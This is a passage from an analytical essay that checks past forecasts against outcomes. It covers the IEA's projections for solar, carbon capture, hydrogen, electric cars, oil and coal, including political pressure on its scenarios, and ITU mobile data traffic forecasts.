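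The IEA's cost assumptions are a more likely explanation for its low forecasts. Claudia Kemfert, of the German Institute for Economic Research, told DW that the IEA had underestimated the fall in renewable costs. Koomey points out in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the price of solar panels has historically dropped by 20% to 25% each time cumulative production doubles, and asks why sales would stay near 100 GW a year for two decades if prices kept falling.

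The arithmetic supports him. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years to the 2017 total of about 400 GW would bring it to 2,400 GW, a sixfold increase, or 2.6 doublings. Panels would then cost 44% to 52% less, yet annual purchases would not have risen. A modeller could have avoided this contradiction only by assuming that panels had stopped getting cheaper or that something other than price held buyers back.

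One such thing is government support. Lapsing subsidies can't explain the flat lines on Hoekstra's chart, because those lines show the New Policies Scenario, which assumes that policies are renewed. They did clearly lower the numbers in the Current Policies Scenario. Koomey compared the two scenarios and found that renewing the policies nearly doubled projected annual installations by 2040 in the 2017 edition and raised them by about half in the 2018 edition.

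Cautious assumptions about new policy cannot explain the low solar forecasts either. If they did, the scenarios that assumed stronger policy should have been too high. In the 2018 edition, the scenario designed to meet climate goals had roughly twice the annual installations of the New Policies Scenario in 2040, probably a little over 200 GW. The world installed 605 GW in 2025 without meeting those goals. Even the net-zero scenario in the 2022 edition, the most ambitious the IEA had published, had annual additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040.

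Koomey concludes that the model treated policy as the main, and perhaps only, driver of solar growth. Under that assumption, constant policy means constant installations. This might hold if policy subsidized a fixed number of gigawatts, but a fixed sum of money buys twice as many panels once the price has halved.

Koomey also suspects that the IEA's model contained hidden caps on solar power. Modellers often limit solar's share of the grid because its output varies with the weather. He and colleagues at Berkeley Lab once found such limits in the US government's energy model, in three layers as he recalls, and they blocked wind power even under high carbon taxes. A cap might make sense at a 20% or 30% share, but it doesn't explain why growth would stop immediately in 2010, when solar supplied a fraction of one percent of the world's electricity. It is unknown whether the IEA's model contained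 a cap, and Hoekstra told pv magazine USA that outsiders could not see how the model worked.

Critics also suspect that the IEA defers to established industries. Teske found a consistent bias towards futures that disrupt fossil fuel companies as little as possible, and told DW he had heard unofficially that the amount of nuclear power in the scenarios was "basically dictated". Hans-Josef Fell, president of the Energy Watch Group, said the IEA acts for the governments that oversee it. Oil Change International's *Off Track* (2018) reported that at least two of the then-latest WEO's authors were on secondment from oil companies that still paid their salaries.

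The secondments are a real conflict of interest, but the rest of the evidence is hearsay and inference from a pattern. The IEA thanked experts from BP, Shell and Total for advice and comments on the 2010 edition, but it also thanked experts from the wind turbine maker Vestas and from Greenpeace, whose representative was Teske himself. The IEA also cut its coal projections quickly when coal use fell short of them, which an agency controlled by the coal industry would be unlikely to do.

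Other forecasters were also cautious about solar. In a comparison of 26 global energy scenarios, the IEA's were among the more conservative, but none of the 26 fully allowed for how fast solar might grow. Forecasts of mobile phone adoption were too low by a factor of about three, even though their sponsors had reason to exaggerate. Incumbents may have made the underestimates of solar worse, but their influence isn't needed to explain them. A model in which policy drives growth and falling costs have little effect would produce the flat projections on its own, and this explanation fits the evidence best.

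### "Scenarios, not forecasts"

The IEA's standing response, which it gave to DW in 2018, is that the criticism rests on "a common misconception about the purpose of the Outlook", which contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions".

The foreword to the 2010 edition makes the best case for leaving future policies out of the projections. Nobuo Tanaka, then the IEA's executive director, called predicting governments "a hazardous business". He wrote that more policies would "surely follow" and that the IEA had not tried to guess them. He was honest about the omission, but it meant that the IEA published a solar figure below its own expectation. Readers who wanted the expected figure should have adjusted it upwards, and the IEA gave them no idea by how much.

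Hoekstra objects in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) that the defence works only if governments added large unplanned subsidies every year, which they did not always do. He also says the IEA never answered people who tried to correct for policy and still found large errors. The IEA could settle the matter by rerunning an old edition with the policies governments actually adopted. The climate scenarios are a rough substitute for that test, and they also projected too little solar.

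IEA spokesman Jon Custer pointed DW to the agency's five-year renewables outlook, which, unlike the WEO, the IEA calls a forecast. That outlook is a cleaner test of the agency's forecasting, because the IEA cannot answer criticism by saying it was not a forecast.

*IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) compares three editions of the IEA’s renewables forecast for 2022 to 2026. The 2020 edition forecast 1,092 GW of new renewable capacity of all kinds, the 2021 edition 1,496 GW, and the 2022 edition about 1,920 GW.

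The IEA attributed the last increase, of 28% between 2021 and 2022, to the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which made fossil fuels expensive and prompted new policies in Europe, the United States, China and India. That explanation is reasonable, but it does not account for the 37% rise the year before, which preceded the invasion.

The world added 800 GW of renewables in 2025, 16% more than in 2024. The two-year total of about 1,490 GW matched what the 2021 edition had forecast for five years. The IEA expected more than 500 GW of solar alone in 2026, which would bring the three-year total to at least 1,990 GW. The 2022 edition will therefore also turn out too low, despite the IEA's largest ever upward revision, even without counting the capacity added in 2022 and 2023.

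Cuff, in *IEA boosts renewables forecasts after record year in clean energy*, describes an earlier upward revision of 13%.

One of the forecasts was too optimistic about renewables. In 2022 the IEA expected them to overtake coal as the largest source of electricity by early 2025. Carbon Brief reported that in 2025 the IEA expected this "by 2026", and in this year's update, covered by TaiyangNews, the IEA still expected it in 2026. Solar panels were installed faster than forecast, but renewables have taken longer to overtake coal, most likely because strong growth in electricity demand kept coal plants busy.

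### Has the gap closed?

The IEA's latest solar forecasts look much more accurate. In October 2025 it forecast almost 600 GW of installations for the year, and the actual total was 605 GW. Nine months of the year had already passed, which made the forecast easier, but earlier editions of the WEO had been wrong even about the first year they projected. The 2025 WEO projects 540 GW a year, only 11% below the 2025 total.

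The IEA has also started revising its forecasts downwards. Its *Renewable electricity* (2025) cut the forecast for US renewable growth to 2030 by almost half, because Washington had ended tax credits early and restricted permits. The forecast fell by almost 40% for US solar, almost 60% for US wind and 27% for offshore wind worldwide. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) notes that the same edition raised its forecasts for India and for the Middle East and North Africa. Forecasters should revise in both directions as policies change, as the IEA did here.

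But the IEA still forecasts roughly flat annual solar installations. Its 2025 forecast had them dipping to a little over 500 GW in 2026 and recovering to close to 700 GW in 2030, according to TaiyangNews. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition forecasts 3,600 GW of new solar from 2026 to 2031. Over six calendar years that is 600 GW a year, almost exactly what the world installed in 2025. The IEA also expects solar generation to grow by about 600 TWh in 2026, the same as in 2025. *Reality keeps surprising the IEA* (Hannam, 2026) reports that a new book on the agency's solar projections renews the old criticism.

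Forecasts of flat annual solar additions may be right this time, partly because limits on grid integration, a weak reason for such forecasts in 2010, are now a serious consideration. De l'Epine reports that grid operators in many places are switching off more solar plants at sunny hours because the grid cannot use the power. She expects solar to pass 20% of electricity demand in probably more than ten countries in 2026. She also argues that the world cannot reach 1,000 GW of new solar a year until markets in Africa and Latin America develop, because China's industry drives so much of the present market.

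Solar additions may already have stopped growing fast. Lopez and his colleagues put installations in 2024 at 593 GW, only 2% below the IEA's count for 2025. But the two figures may not be comparable, because some statistics rate panels by the direct current they produce and others by the alternating current that reaches the grid. De l'Epine calls this a continuing source of confusion.

The LUT group, by contrast, expects the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030 and perhaps 3,000 GW a year during the 2030s. In the IEA's *Renewables' global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* (2025), three-quarters of the large renewables developers surveyed kept their deployment goals at about the previous year's level and a fifth raised them. Carbon Brief reported on December 4 that the IEA calls the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz the largest energy shock in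 history and says in the 2026 WEO that it is "turbocharging" electrification. The last energy crisis led the IEA to raise its five-year forecast by 28% in one edition.

The two sides' predictions can be checked against solar capacity at the end of 2031. The IEA's forecast implies that capacity will grow from 2,900 GW to about 6,500 GW by then. If it kept growing at 28% a year, as it did from 2017 to 2025, it would reach nearly 13,000 GW. The outcome will most likely fall between these figures, and the IEA's record gives reason to expect it above the agency's own. The gap between forecast and outcome has closed for forecasts a year or so ahead, but nobody will know until about 2030 whether it has closed for forecasts five or ten years ahead.

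### Did the low numbers hold solar back?

Corporate Knights' *Flawed forecasts* lists investors, government ministers and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, among those who use the WEO as a guide. pv magazine's *IEA leads governments off the Paris Agreement track, report states* (2018) reports a claim by Oil Change International and the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a think tank, that the WEO's scenarios steered government decisions towards too much fossil fuel. Fell told DW that the scenarios were probably "a major culprit" in the world's neglect of renewables.

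The influence of the IEA's scenarios is easiest to trace in climate science. Researchers often calibrate the IPCC's scenarios to the IEA's, according to Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*. In a comparison that fed into the IPCC's work, solar supplied 8 to 35 exajoules of electricity in 2050 in scenarios that kept warming below 2 °C. Solar panels produced 2,800 TWh in 2025, or about 10 exajoules, so the world has already passed the bottom of that range, 25 years early. Those scenarios relied heavily on biomass and on capturing carbon from coal plants, and low solar figures made both look more necessary.

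The argument that the projections affected investment rests on reasoning, chiefly by energy researchers who examined the solar projections in 2018. If an authoritative body projects a small market for solar, investors and inventors put less money into it, governments plan for less of it, and growth slows. Higher projections would have had the opposite effect. This is plausible, and because solar gets cheaper as factories build more of it, even a small early boost could have compounded.

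No one has measured how much faster solar would have grown if the WEO's projections had been more accurate. Annual solar installations rose from about 7 GW in 2009 to 605 GW in 2025 while the best-known projections showed them barely rising, so many investors either didn't read the WEO or didn't believe it. A proper test would need to compare decisions that drew directly on the WEO, such as national power plans or lenders' market assessments, with similar decisions that did not.

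## Carbon capture, electric cars and the dispute over IEA scenarios, 2009 to 2026

The IEA's figures for carbon capture were far too high in the same years that its solar figures were too low. Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means separating carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power station or factory, piping it away and injecting it deep underground. The carbon capture figures came from a scenario built by setting a climate goal and then working out the cheapest way to meet it.

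### A hundred capture projects by 2020

In 2008 energy ministers from the G8, a group of large industrial countries, asked the IEA for plans to speed up low-carbon technologies. The IEA's *Technology Roadmap* (2009) was the plan for carbon capture and storage (CCS). It starts from an IEA scenario called BLUE Map, in which energy emissions halve by 2050. In the cheapest mix of measures the IEA's model found, CCS provides about a fifth of the cut, and the same cut without CCS would cost 70% more. The IEA then used typical project sizes in each industry to convert the tonnes to be captured into a number of projects.

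The scenario had 100 carbon capture projects in 2020, 850 in 2030 and 3,400 in 2050. The first 100 would capture about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 130 million from 38 power projects and 168 million from 62 projects in industry, gas processing and fuel production. Only four full-scale projects were capturing, transporting and storing carbon dioxide in 2009, so companies would have had to open about ten a year in the 2010s and an average of 85 a year over the whole period to 2050.

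By 2020 roughly two dozen commercial carbon capture facilities were running, with the capacity to capture about 40 million tonnes a year, or 13% of the tonnage in the roadmap. The shortfall was largest in electricity generation. Capture equipment had started up at two large power plants, Boundary Dam in Canada and Petra Nova in Texas, but Petra Nova's owners switched off the equipment there in 2020.

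OGN's *Global CCS capacity set to quintuple by 2030, driven by policy momentum* reports that the Global CCS Institute counted 77 facilities in 2025, capturing 64 million tonnes a year. That is 77% of the roadmap's 2020 target for projects but only 21% of its target for tonnes, because the average facility captures 0.8 million tonnes a year, compared with 3 million in the roadmap.

None of this was a forecasting error if the roadmap only described what halving emissions would take. The IEA called its growth path ambitious, and Eco-Business' *Global carbon capture plans lag climate target* reported the figure as the number of projects "needed". But the IEA also used predictive language in the roadmap, writing that CCS "is projected to capture" over 10 billion tonnes in 2050 and that capture at cement and steel plants "is forecast to account for" most of the industrial total. A reader who turned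 straight to the charts could easily have taken them for a forecast.

The closest thing to an expectation was a list in IEA slides from 2009 of more than 70 carbon capture projects planned worldwide. About 20 projects opened in the next eleven years, fewer than a third of the number planned, and some of those may not have been on the list.

Public funding for CCS initially looked adequate. The IEA put the need at $5 billion to $6.5 billion a year, and governments pledged more than $26 billion within two years, but they later withdrew much of it. Norway's prime minister had compared CCS to a moon landing and promised to capture 2 million tonnes a year at the Mongstad refinery, but the government cancelled the full-scale plant in 2013. The United States announced FutureGen, a $1 billion coal plant with carbon capture, in 2003 and stopped funding it in 2015. Capturing carbon dioxide raises a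 power company's costs and brings in no extra revenue unless a government pays for the service or an oil company buys the gas to push more oil out of old wells. This is why so many of the projects that opened were at gas processing plants, where separation is cheap.

### Required, announced and under construction

The IEA's later scenarios needed less carbon capture, even though their climate goals became stricter. IEA (2013) replaced the roadmap's goal of 100 projects by 2020 with a "solid foundation for deployment" starting by that year. Energy Skeptic's *Carbon capture and storage (CCS) technology roadmap 2013 IEA* puts the total to be stored by 2050 at about 120 billion tonnes of CO2. The 2009 figure was 145 billion.

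| IEA publication | Goal | 2020 (million tonnes a year) | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 roadmap | Halve emissions by 2050 | 298 | – | about 10,100 |
| 2013 roadmap | Limit warming to 2 °C | 50 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| 2021 net-zero study | Net zero emissions by 2050 | – | 1,600 | 7,600 |
| 2023 update | Net zero emissions by 2050 | – | 1,000 | 6,000 |

A net-zero goal allows far less pollution than a 50% cut, so it should need more capture if nothing else changes. But solar panels and batteries became much cheaper in the meantime, so the model could use more of them in place of capture. The 2009 figure therefore overestimated both how much capture governments would pay for and how much the goal required, the latter because the model had underestimated the alternatives.

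Hydrogen has followed the same course over a shorter period. Producers can make it with low emissions by splitting water with clean electricity, or from natural gas if they store the carbon dioxide. The pathway in the IEA's 2021 net-zero study required about 150 million tonnes of low-emissions hydrogen in 2030, and the 2023 update required about 70 million. Producers made less than 1 million tonnes in 2024. In 2025, the IEA's annual hydrogen review, which adds up the projects companies have announced, cut its total for 2030 from 49 million tonnes to 37 million.

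For both technologies, the gap between a requirement and a reasonable expectation shows up clearly when the figures for 2030 stand side by side.

| For 2030 (million tonnes a year) | Required for net zero | Companies have announced | Running, being built or funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide captured | 1,000 | about 430 | 108 |
| Low-emission hydrogen | 70 | 37 | about 4 |

In a 2025 commentary, the IEA wrote that capacity was "now set to reach" 430 million tonnes, which is worded as a forecast, though the number is a sum of proposals. The 108 million is the 64 million tonnes captured in 2025 plus 44 million under construction. If companies complete the same share of their plans as they did after 2009, capacity in 2030 will be about 160 million tonnes. A year after the commentary, the IEA reported that capacity running or under construction had grown by more than 10%, despite delays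 and cancellations. Reaching 1 billion tonnes by 2030 would take growth of over 70% a year.

### Electric cars

The IEA's projections of expected electric car adoption were at first too low, as they were for solar. The central scenario in the 2016 World Energy Outlook projected that the world's electric car fleet would grow from 1.3 million in 2015 to more than 30 million in 2025 and more than 150 million in 2040.

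The electric car fleet reached almost 58 million at the end of 2024, by the IEA's count, and drivers bought about 20 million more in 2025. The total for 2025 was therefore above 75 million, or about two and a half times the projection (a log ratio of about −0.9). The IEA had expected the fleet to grow by 37% a year for a decade, and it grew by about 50% a year. That 13-point error is about as large as the one telecoms forecasters made for mobile phones.

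The IEA publishes a report on electric vehicles every year, so its forecasts can be compared by year of publication. The figures below come from each report's central scenario and include vans, buses and trucks but not two- or three-wheelers.

| Edition | Electric vehicles in 2030 (million) | Average yearly increase needed after 2025 (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 125 | 9 |
| 2020 | almost 140 | 12 |
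| 2021 | 145 | 13 |
| 2022 | 200 | 24 |
| 2023 | 240 | 32 |
| 2024 | 250 | 34 |

The last column assumes about 80 million vehicles at the end of 2025 and ignores scrapping. Even if sales stay at 20 million a year, the total will pass the 2018 edition's figure for 2030 early in 2028. The forecasts in editions up to 2021 will almost certainly prove too low. But the 2024 figure requires sales to grow by nearly 20% every year until 2030, which would be hard to achieve, so it could well prove too high.

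So the solar pattern repeated only in part. The IEA raised its electric vehicle projection in successive editions, but the projections were never flat, and the biggest revision, between 2021 and 2022, followed a year in which sales doubled and governments in Europe and America adopted stronger policies. Because the IEA leaves out future policy, it could hardly have included those policies in 2018.

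These revisions also affect forecasts of oil demand. The 2016 edition projected that electric cars would reduce oil demand by about 1.3 million barrels a day in 2040. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035* reports that electric vehicles displace more than 11 million barrels a day in one case in the 2026 edition, where governments respond to an energy crisis by electrifying faster. That case assumes more policy than the old central scenario did, so not all of the difference is a correction.

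### How the choice of scenario moves the peak

From 2010 the IEA's central case was the New Policies Scenario, which it renamed the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) in 2019. The IEA also published the Current Policies Scenario (CPS), which leaves out plans that governments have not yet put into law. In 2020 it dropped the CPS, writing that it was "difficult to imagine" such a path prevailing. A year later it added a full scenario for net zero emissions by 2050, which works backwards from the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

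After 2020, every scenario in the book assumed at least the stated policies, which removed the top end of the range. By the 2024 edition, all three scenarios had oil demand peaking before 2030, according to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025). The IEA restored the CPS in 2025, with oil demand rising from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 105 million in 2035 and 113 million in 2050. Newspapers reported that the IEA now saw no peak.

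The IEA's projections under stated policies had barely changed. Carbon Brief pointed out that oil demand in 2030 under STEPS was about the same as in the previous edition and still peaked around 2030. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states, similarly objected that comparing the CPS with the previous year's headline scenario was misleading, since the CPS had been absent since 2019.

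The IEA's message to investors still changed. In 2024 it wrote that the risk of too little investment in oil had "receded". S&P Global reported that a year later the IEA estimated a need for 25 million barrels a day from new projects over the next decade. S&P Global attributed the change to the return of the CPS.

The CPS rests on strong assumptions, although it sounds like a neutral baseline. In this scenario, Japan and South Korea fail to carry out their latest electricity plans, EU countries break their promises to close coal plants, and electric cars never gain a larger share of sales in India or the United States. The IEA warned against calling it "business as usual", because continued change is normal in markets where new technologies are already spreading. STEPS is also stricter than its critics often suggest. The IEA doesn't count a target as met just because a government has announced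 it, but first assesses whether markets, infrastructure and finance would allow it.

The date of peak demand, which makes the headlines, is especially unreliable in either scenario, because a forecast can be close on the quantity and wrong on the peak by a decade. If demand is growing by 1% a year and growth slows by 0.2 points every year, demand peaks after five years. If growth starts at 2% instead, the peak comes after ten years, although demand after five years is only about 5% higher. The 2025 edition raised its projection of gas demand in 2030 by 7%, and the projected peak in gas moved from before 2030 to 2035.

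### The peak in coal

Coal is the best test of these statements because the IEA has been making them about coal the longest. The table is based on Carbon Brief's accounts of the successive editions.

| Edition | Coal demand under stated policies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | May already have peaked | Passed its old record in 2022 |
| 2020 | In "structural" decline | Rose by about 18% from 2020 to 2025 |
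| 2022 | Peak "within a few years" | New record every year to 2025 |
| 2024 | Peak before 2030 | Open |
| 2025 | At a peak or very close to one | Open |

The IEA's annual coal reports put world use at about 7.5 billion tonnes in 2020 and 8.85 billion in 2025. Its statements in 2018 and 2020 were therefore wrong. The pandemic had cut coal use in 2020, and the IEA did not expect it to return to its pre-crisis level, but it did within two years. The 2022 statement may still prove correct if 2025 turns out to be the peak year.

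The IEA's coal reports are a fairer test of what it expected than the Outlook, which contains scenarios rather than forecasts. The 2020 report forecast that coal demand would level off at about 7.4 billion tonnes by 2025. Demand that year was 20% higher, a large error over five years for a fuel whose use usually changes by 1% or 2% a year. Russia's invasion of Ukraine accounts for some of the error because it made gas expensive, but growing electricity demand in China and India probably accounts for more.

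Almost every edition since 2018 has placed the coal peak in the recent past or the near future, and the date has moved later over time, as turning points do in early S-curve fits. The IEA has good reasons to expect a peak eventually, such as the falling cost of solar power and a less coal-intensive Chinese economy. But those reasons already applied in 2018, and they were not enough to predict when growth would stop. The 2025 edition raised its projection for coal use in 2030 by 6% after one more year of data.

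### Pressure from Washington

Some Republicans in the United States argued that the IEA's projections of near-term peaks were discouraging investment in oil, gas and coal. In July 2025 Politico reported that senior Trump administration officials had been complaining publicly for months. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the peak-demand projections "nonsensical", according to the Oman Observer's *Oil & Gas demand to grow until 2050, peak around 2030*. That November the IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario (CPS) and put it first among the scenarios in both the text and the data tables.

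Carbon Brief and AGSI both attribute the scenario's return to this pressure. According to New Energy World (2025), Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, gave another reason, that governments' policies now diverged substantially. The IEA also argued that the scenario was worth revisiting now that the pandemic was over. These reasons have merit, because a range of scenarios is too narrow if it leaves out the possibility that governments will abandon their plans, as the American government was doing. But policies had been diverging before the complaints began, and the timing of the scenario's return is hard to explain without those complaints.

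The United States has influence over the IEA partly because it helps fund the agency. Carbon Brief puts the US share of the IEA's budget at 14%, while Reuters reported US dues of about $6 million out of $22 million, or 27%. The figures probably differ because the agency also spends large voluntary contributions.

In February 2026 Wright gave the IEA a year to drop its support for net zero or lose the United States as a member, according to Business Standard's *US gives IEA one-year deadline to drop net zero focus* (2026). Birol would not comment on the demand to remove the net-zero scenario. The ministers' meeting that week ended without its usual joint declaration, and E&E News' *A quiet climate retreat at IEA* reported that climate change, which had dominated recent meetings, barely came up. European ministers resisted. In E&E News' *Europe defies Trump team over IEA climate fight*, Jonathan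 Elkind, a former US energy official, said the vast majority of members would reject the idea that climate is none of the agency's business.

Governments have pushed the scenarios in the other direction too. The IEA produced its 2021 net-zero study at the request of Britain, which was hosting that year's climate summit. In both cases, politics visibly affected which scenarios the IEA published and which it put first. There is no evidence that Washington changed the calculations inside STEPS. The upward revisions in 2025 were modest, and new American policy would have justified some of them anyway.

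### Too green, or too kind to fossil fuels

Mark Mills, who runs the NCEA, an American think tank, argued in its *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* (2026) that earlier editions were too green. He said the IEA's scenarios had for years relied on promises and aspirations that drifted away from observed outcomes, and that the CPS is a more realistic baseline for judging what politicians and investors hope for. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, expects higher oil demand than the CPS does. It forecasts 123 million barrels a day in 2050 and slightly raised its long-term forecast in June 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OPEC sticks to robust oil demand outlook, sees no peak to 2050* (2026).

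The criticism that the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS) relies on government promises is weak, because the scenario excludes targets that governments have not backed with policy. The criticism that IEA scenarios have underestimated fossil fuel demand is stronger. Coal demand has repeatedly exceeded the IEA's expectations. The central scenario in the World Energy Outlook 2010 had oil demand reaching about 99 million barrels a day in 2035, but it was already 100 million in 2024.

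But anyone who had used the 2019 CPS as the realistic baseline would have planned for too much oil. That edition, the last before the IEA dropped the scenario, projected oil demand of about 120 million barrels a day in 2040. The revived 2025 version projects only 113 million in 2050.

Climate advocates argue the opposite. Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) reports that the think tank Ember responded to the 2025 edition by saying STEPS should be treated as "a floor [and] not a ceiling", because it leaves out exponential growth in new technologies and some announced commitments. The solar record and the early electric car projections support this view, but it is too strong as a rule for the future. Governments sometimes withdraw stated policies, as the United States did with its tax credits for renewables, and clean technologies can fall short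 of IEA scenarios, as carbon capture and hydrogen did.

Each side is mostly right about the figures it chooses to check. The IEA's central scenarios have been too low for solar power, electric cars and coal, and underestimating electricity demand can cause both the solar and coal errors. A reader who checks only the coal figures will conclude that the agency wants fossil fuels to disappear, while one who checks only the solar figures will conclude that it is protecting them. The IEA does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. If it did, both sides could test their complaints.

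### The 2026 edition

The IEA published the 2026 Outlook on November 19, nine months after American and Israeli bombing of Iran set off a crisis that has restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through the strait. The IEA estimated that the market had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil because of the conflict.

The IEA had already warned in its 2024 edition that conflict in the Middle East could disrupt supplies through the Strait of Hormuz. It also expected oil markets to ease in the following years, with spare production capacity growing to 8 million barrels a day by 2030. A scenario based on policies has no obvious way to include a war, so the warning did not change the projections.

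The edition keeps the CPS, STEPS and the net-zero scenario, so the IEA had not met Wright's demand three months before the deadline. According to Carbon Brief, the main scenarios changed little from 2025. Even so large a shock had little effect on them because STEPS responds to a crisis only once governments turn their reactions into policy.

The IEA added an Additional Response Case, in which governments react to a prolonged risk in the Strait of Hormuz by electrifying faster, using energy more efficiently and importing less fuel. Oil demand falls to 97 million barrels a day in 2035, compared with just over 101 million under STEPS, and to 85 million in 2050. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) reports that the oil that has to pass through the strait drops from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to under 2 million by 2035.

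Birol told reporters that none of the scenarios were forecasts, but he also made a confident forecast of his own when he said he saw no credible way for the energy world to return to what it had been. In the 2022 edition, the IEA wrote that the invasion of Ukraine had "turbo-charged" the shift away from fossil fuels, and Birol now uses the same word for the effect of Hormuz on electrification. After 2022 the world installed renewables much faster than the IEA had expected, but it also burned record amounts of coal.

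The war will make it harder to judge forecasts of when oil demand will peak. In May the IEA forecast that demand would fall by 420,000 barrels a day in 2026, to 104 million, which was 1.3 million below its pre-war forecast, according to Frontier Africa Reports' *Global Oil Demand to Fall 420,000 Barrels in 2026, says IEA* (2026). (The agency's monthly oil reports give higher totals than the Outlook, partly because they include biofuels.) If demand never recovers, 2025 will have been the peak, about five years earlier than under STEPS, and the IEA will appear to have been too cautious. If it recovers and keeps growing, OPEC will claim to have been right. A fair assessment would have to separate the effect of the war from the effect of electric cars. The best starting point is the pre-war figure for 2026, because the IEA published it as a forecast rather than a scenario.

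## Mobile data traffic and radio spectrum, 2011 to 2026

Mobile networks share the airwaves with radar, satellites, broadcasters and amateur radio operators. Every three or four years, the ITU holds a world radio conference where governments decide which frequency bands mobile networks may use. National regulators then license those bands. Because this takes years, planners need long-range forecasts. Forecasters in the 1990s badly underestimated how many people would buy mobile phones. By 2011, it was harder to forecast how much data the phones would use than how many people would buy them.

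The ITU published three reports on the subject. *Assessment of the global mobile broadband deployments and forecasts* (2011) collected other organizations' forecasts. *Future spectrum requirements estimate for terrestrial IMT* (2014) used those forecasts to estimate how much spectrum IMT, the ITU's name for third-generation networks and their successors, would need in 2020. *IMT traffic estimates for the years 2020 to 2030* (Report M.2370, 2015) extended the traffic figures to 2030.

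### A curve through eight points

Report M.2370 contains three separate estimates, which its footnotes attribute to China, the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson and its Finnish rival Nokia. China's estimate is the most detailed.

China started from the world's monthly mobile traffic, which rose from 0.9 petabytes (PB, a million gigabytes) in 2005 to 885 PB in 2012. Traffic more than quadrupled in the first year and grew by 48% in the last. China fitted a power function to the yearly growth rates, which means a curve of the form

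growth = a · t^b

where t counts the years and b is negative if growth is slowing. Such a curve falls steeply at first and then more and more gently. China's figures imply growth of about 70% a year from 2012 to 2020, 57% from 2020 to 2025 and 53% from 2025 to 2030. That gave 607 exabytes (EB, a thousand petabytes) a month in 2025 and 5,016 EB in 2030.

In its June *Mobility Report*, Ericsson (2026) put traffic at the end of 2025 at 203 EB a month, or 146 EB without fixed wireless access, which is home broadband delivered over a mobile network. The larger figure is the fairer comparison because the ITU listed the replacement of fixed lines as one of the causes of growth.

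| 2012 to 2025 | Traffic in 2025 (EB a month) | Multiple of 2012 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's forecast | 607 | 686 | 65% |
| Outcome, with fixed wireless | 203 | 229 | 52% |
| Outcome, without fixed wireless | 146 | 165 | 48% |

Forecasting growth of 65% a year when the actual rate was 52% adds an error of a factor of about 1.09 each year. Compounded over 13 years, this makes the forecast three times the actual figure (a log ratio of +1.10).

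The miss is probably a little larger than that, because the outcome figure comes from Ericsson, which probably counts more traffic than China's sources did. China took its starting figures from operators, consultancies and the American network company Cisco. Ericsson's count for 2014, which the ITU also printed, is twice China's figure for 2013, and traffic was unlikely to double in that year.

Almost all the error arose after 2020. China's forecast growth rates imply traffic of about 63 EB a month in 2020. Traffic was just over 30 EB a month in mid-2019, according to Ericsson's *Mobile network traffic Q2 2026*, and growth was slowing, so it had probably reached 50 to 60 EB by the end of 2020. Over the next five years it grew by about 30% a year, whereas China had forecast 57%. A chart in *Mobile data traffic* (2025), by the Swiss communications regulator ComCom, shows annual growth falling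 from nearly 100% in 2018 to 20–25% in 2024.

Ericsson's June forecast for 2031 is 515 EB a month, or 328 EB without fixed wireless. In November, Ericsson (2026) extended the forecast to 2032, when it expects 582 EB a month, or 373 EB without fixed wireless. If that is right, it will be 2033 before the world carries the traffic that China forecast for 2025.

Simply extending a recent growth rate would not reliably have done better. Extending the 2012 rate of 48% gives 148 EB for 2025, almost exactly the actual traffic excluding fixed wireless. But the ITU report also contains data for 2013, when traffic grew by 78%, and extending that rate gives about 1,620 EB. One more year of data changes the forecast by a factor of eleven, so no single figure for 2030 deserved much weight.

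### Phones and machines

China used the same kind of curve to forecast that mobile subscriptions, not counting connected machines, would reach 13.8 billion in 2025. Ericsson counted about 8.8 billion, so the forecast was 57% too high. Subscriptions had grown by 2.1% a year since 2013, against a forecast of 6.0%.

ITU statistics in the same report already showed annual growth in subscriptions slowing from 24.5% in 2006 to 3.8% in 2014, when there were 95.5 subscriptions for every 100 people. Adding the same number of subscriptions every year as in 2014 would have given 9.7 billion for 2025, only 10% too high. Forecasters in the 1990s had assumed too low a ceiling on subscriptions, but China's forecast assumed 17.1 billion in 2030, or about two for every person alive.

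About a third of the overestimate of traffic from people's devices came from forecasting too many subscriptions, and the rest came from assuming too much data per subscription. China expected 39.4 gigabytes (GB) per subscription per month in 2025, but the actual average was about 17 GB.

The forecast for connected machines, such as smart meters and cars with their own mobile connection, was further off. China fitted an S-curve to the number of machines per person using four data points, from 213 million machines in 2010 to 422 million in 2013. It assumed that growth would be fastest around 2020 and that the market would not saturate before 2030, which gave 7 billion machines in 2020 and 97 billion in 2030.

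Ericsson counted 4.5 billion machines connected to mobile networks at the end of 2025 and expects 7.8 billion in 2031. If the number grew at a steady rate between 2013 and 2025, it was about 1.7 billion in 2020, a quarter of the 7 billion forecast for that year. The total should reach 7 billion around 2030, ten years later than forecast.

S-curves fitted to early data usually forecast too low, but this forecast was too high. The forecaster chose the curve's turning point, and with only four data points to fit, the 97 billion figure came from the assumptions.

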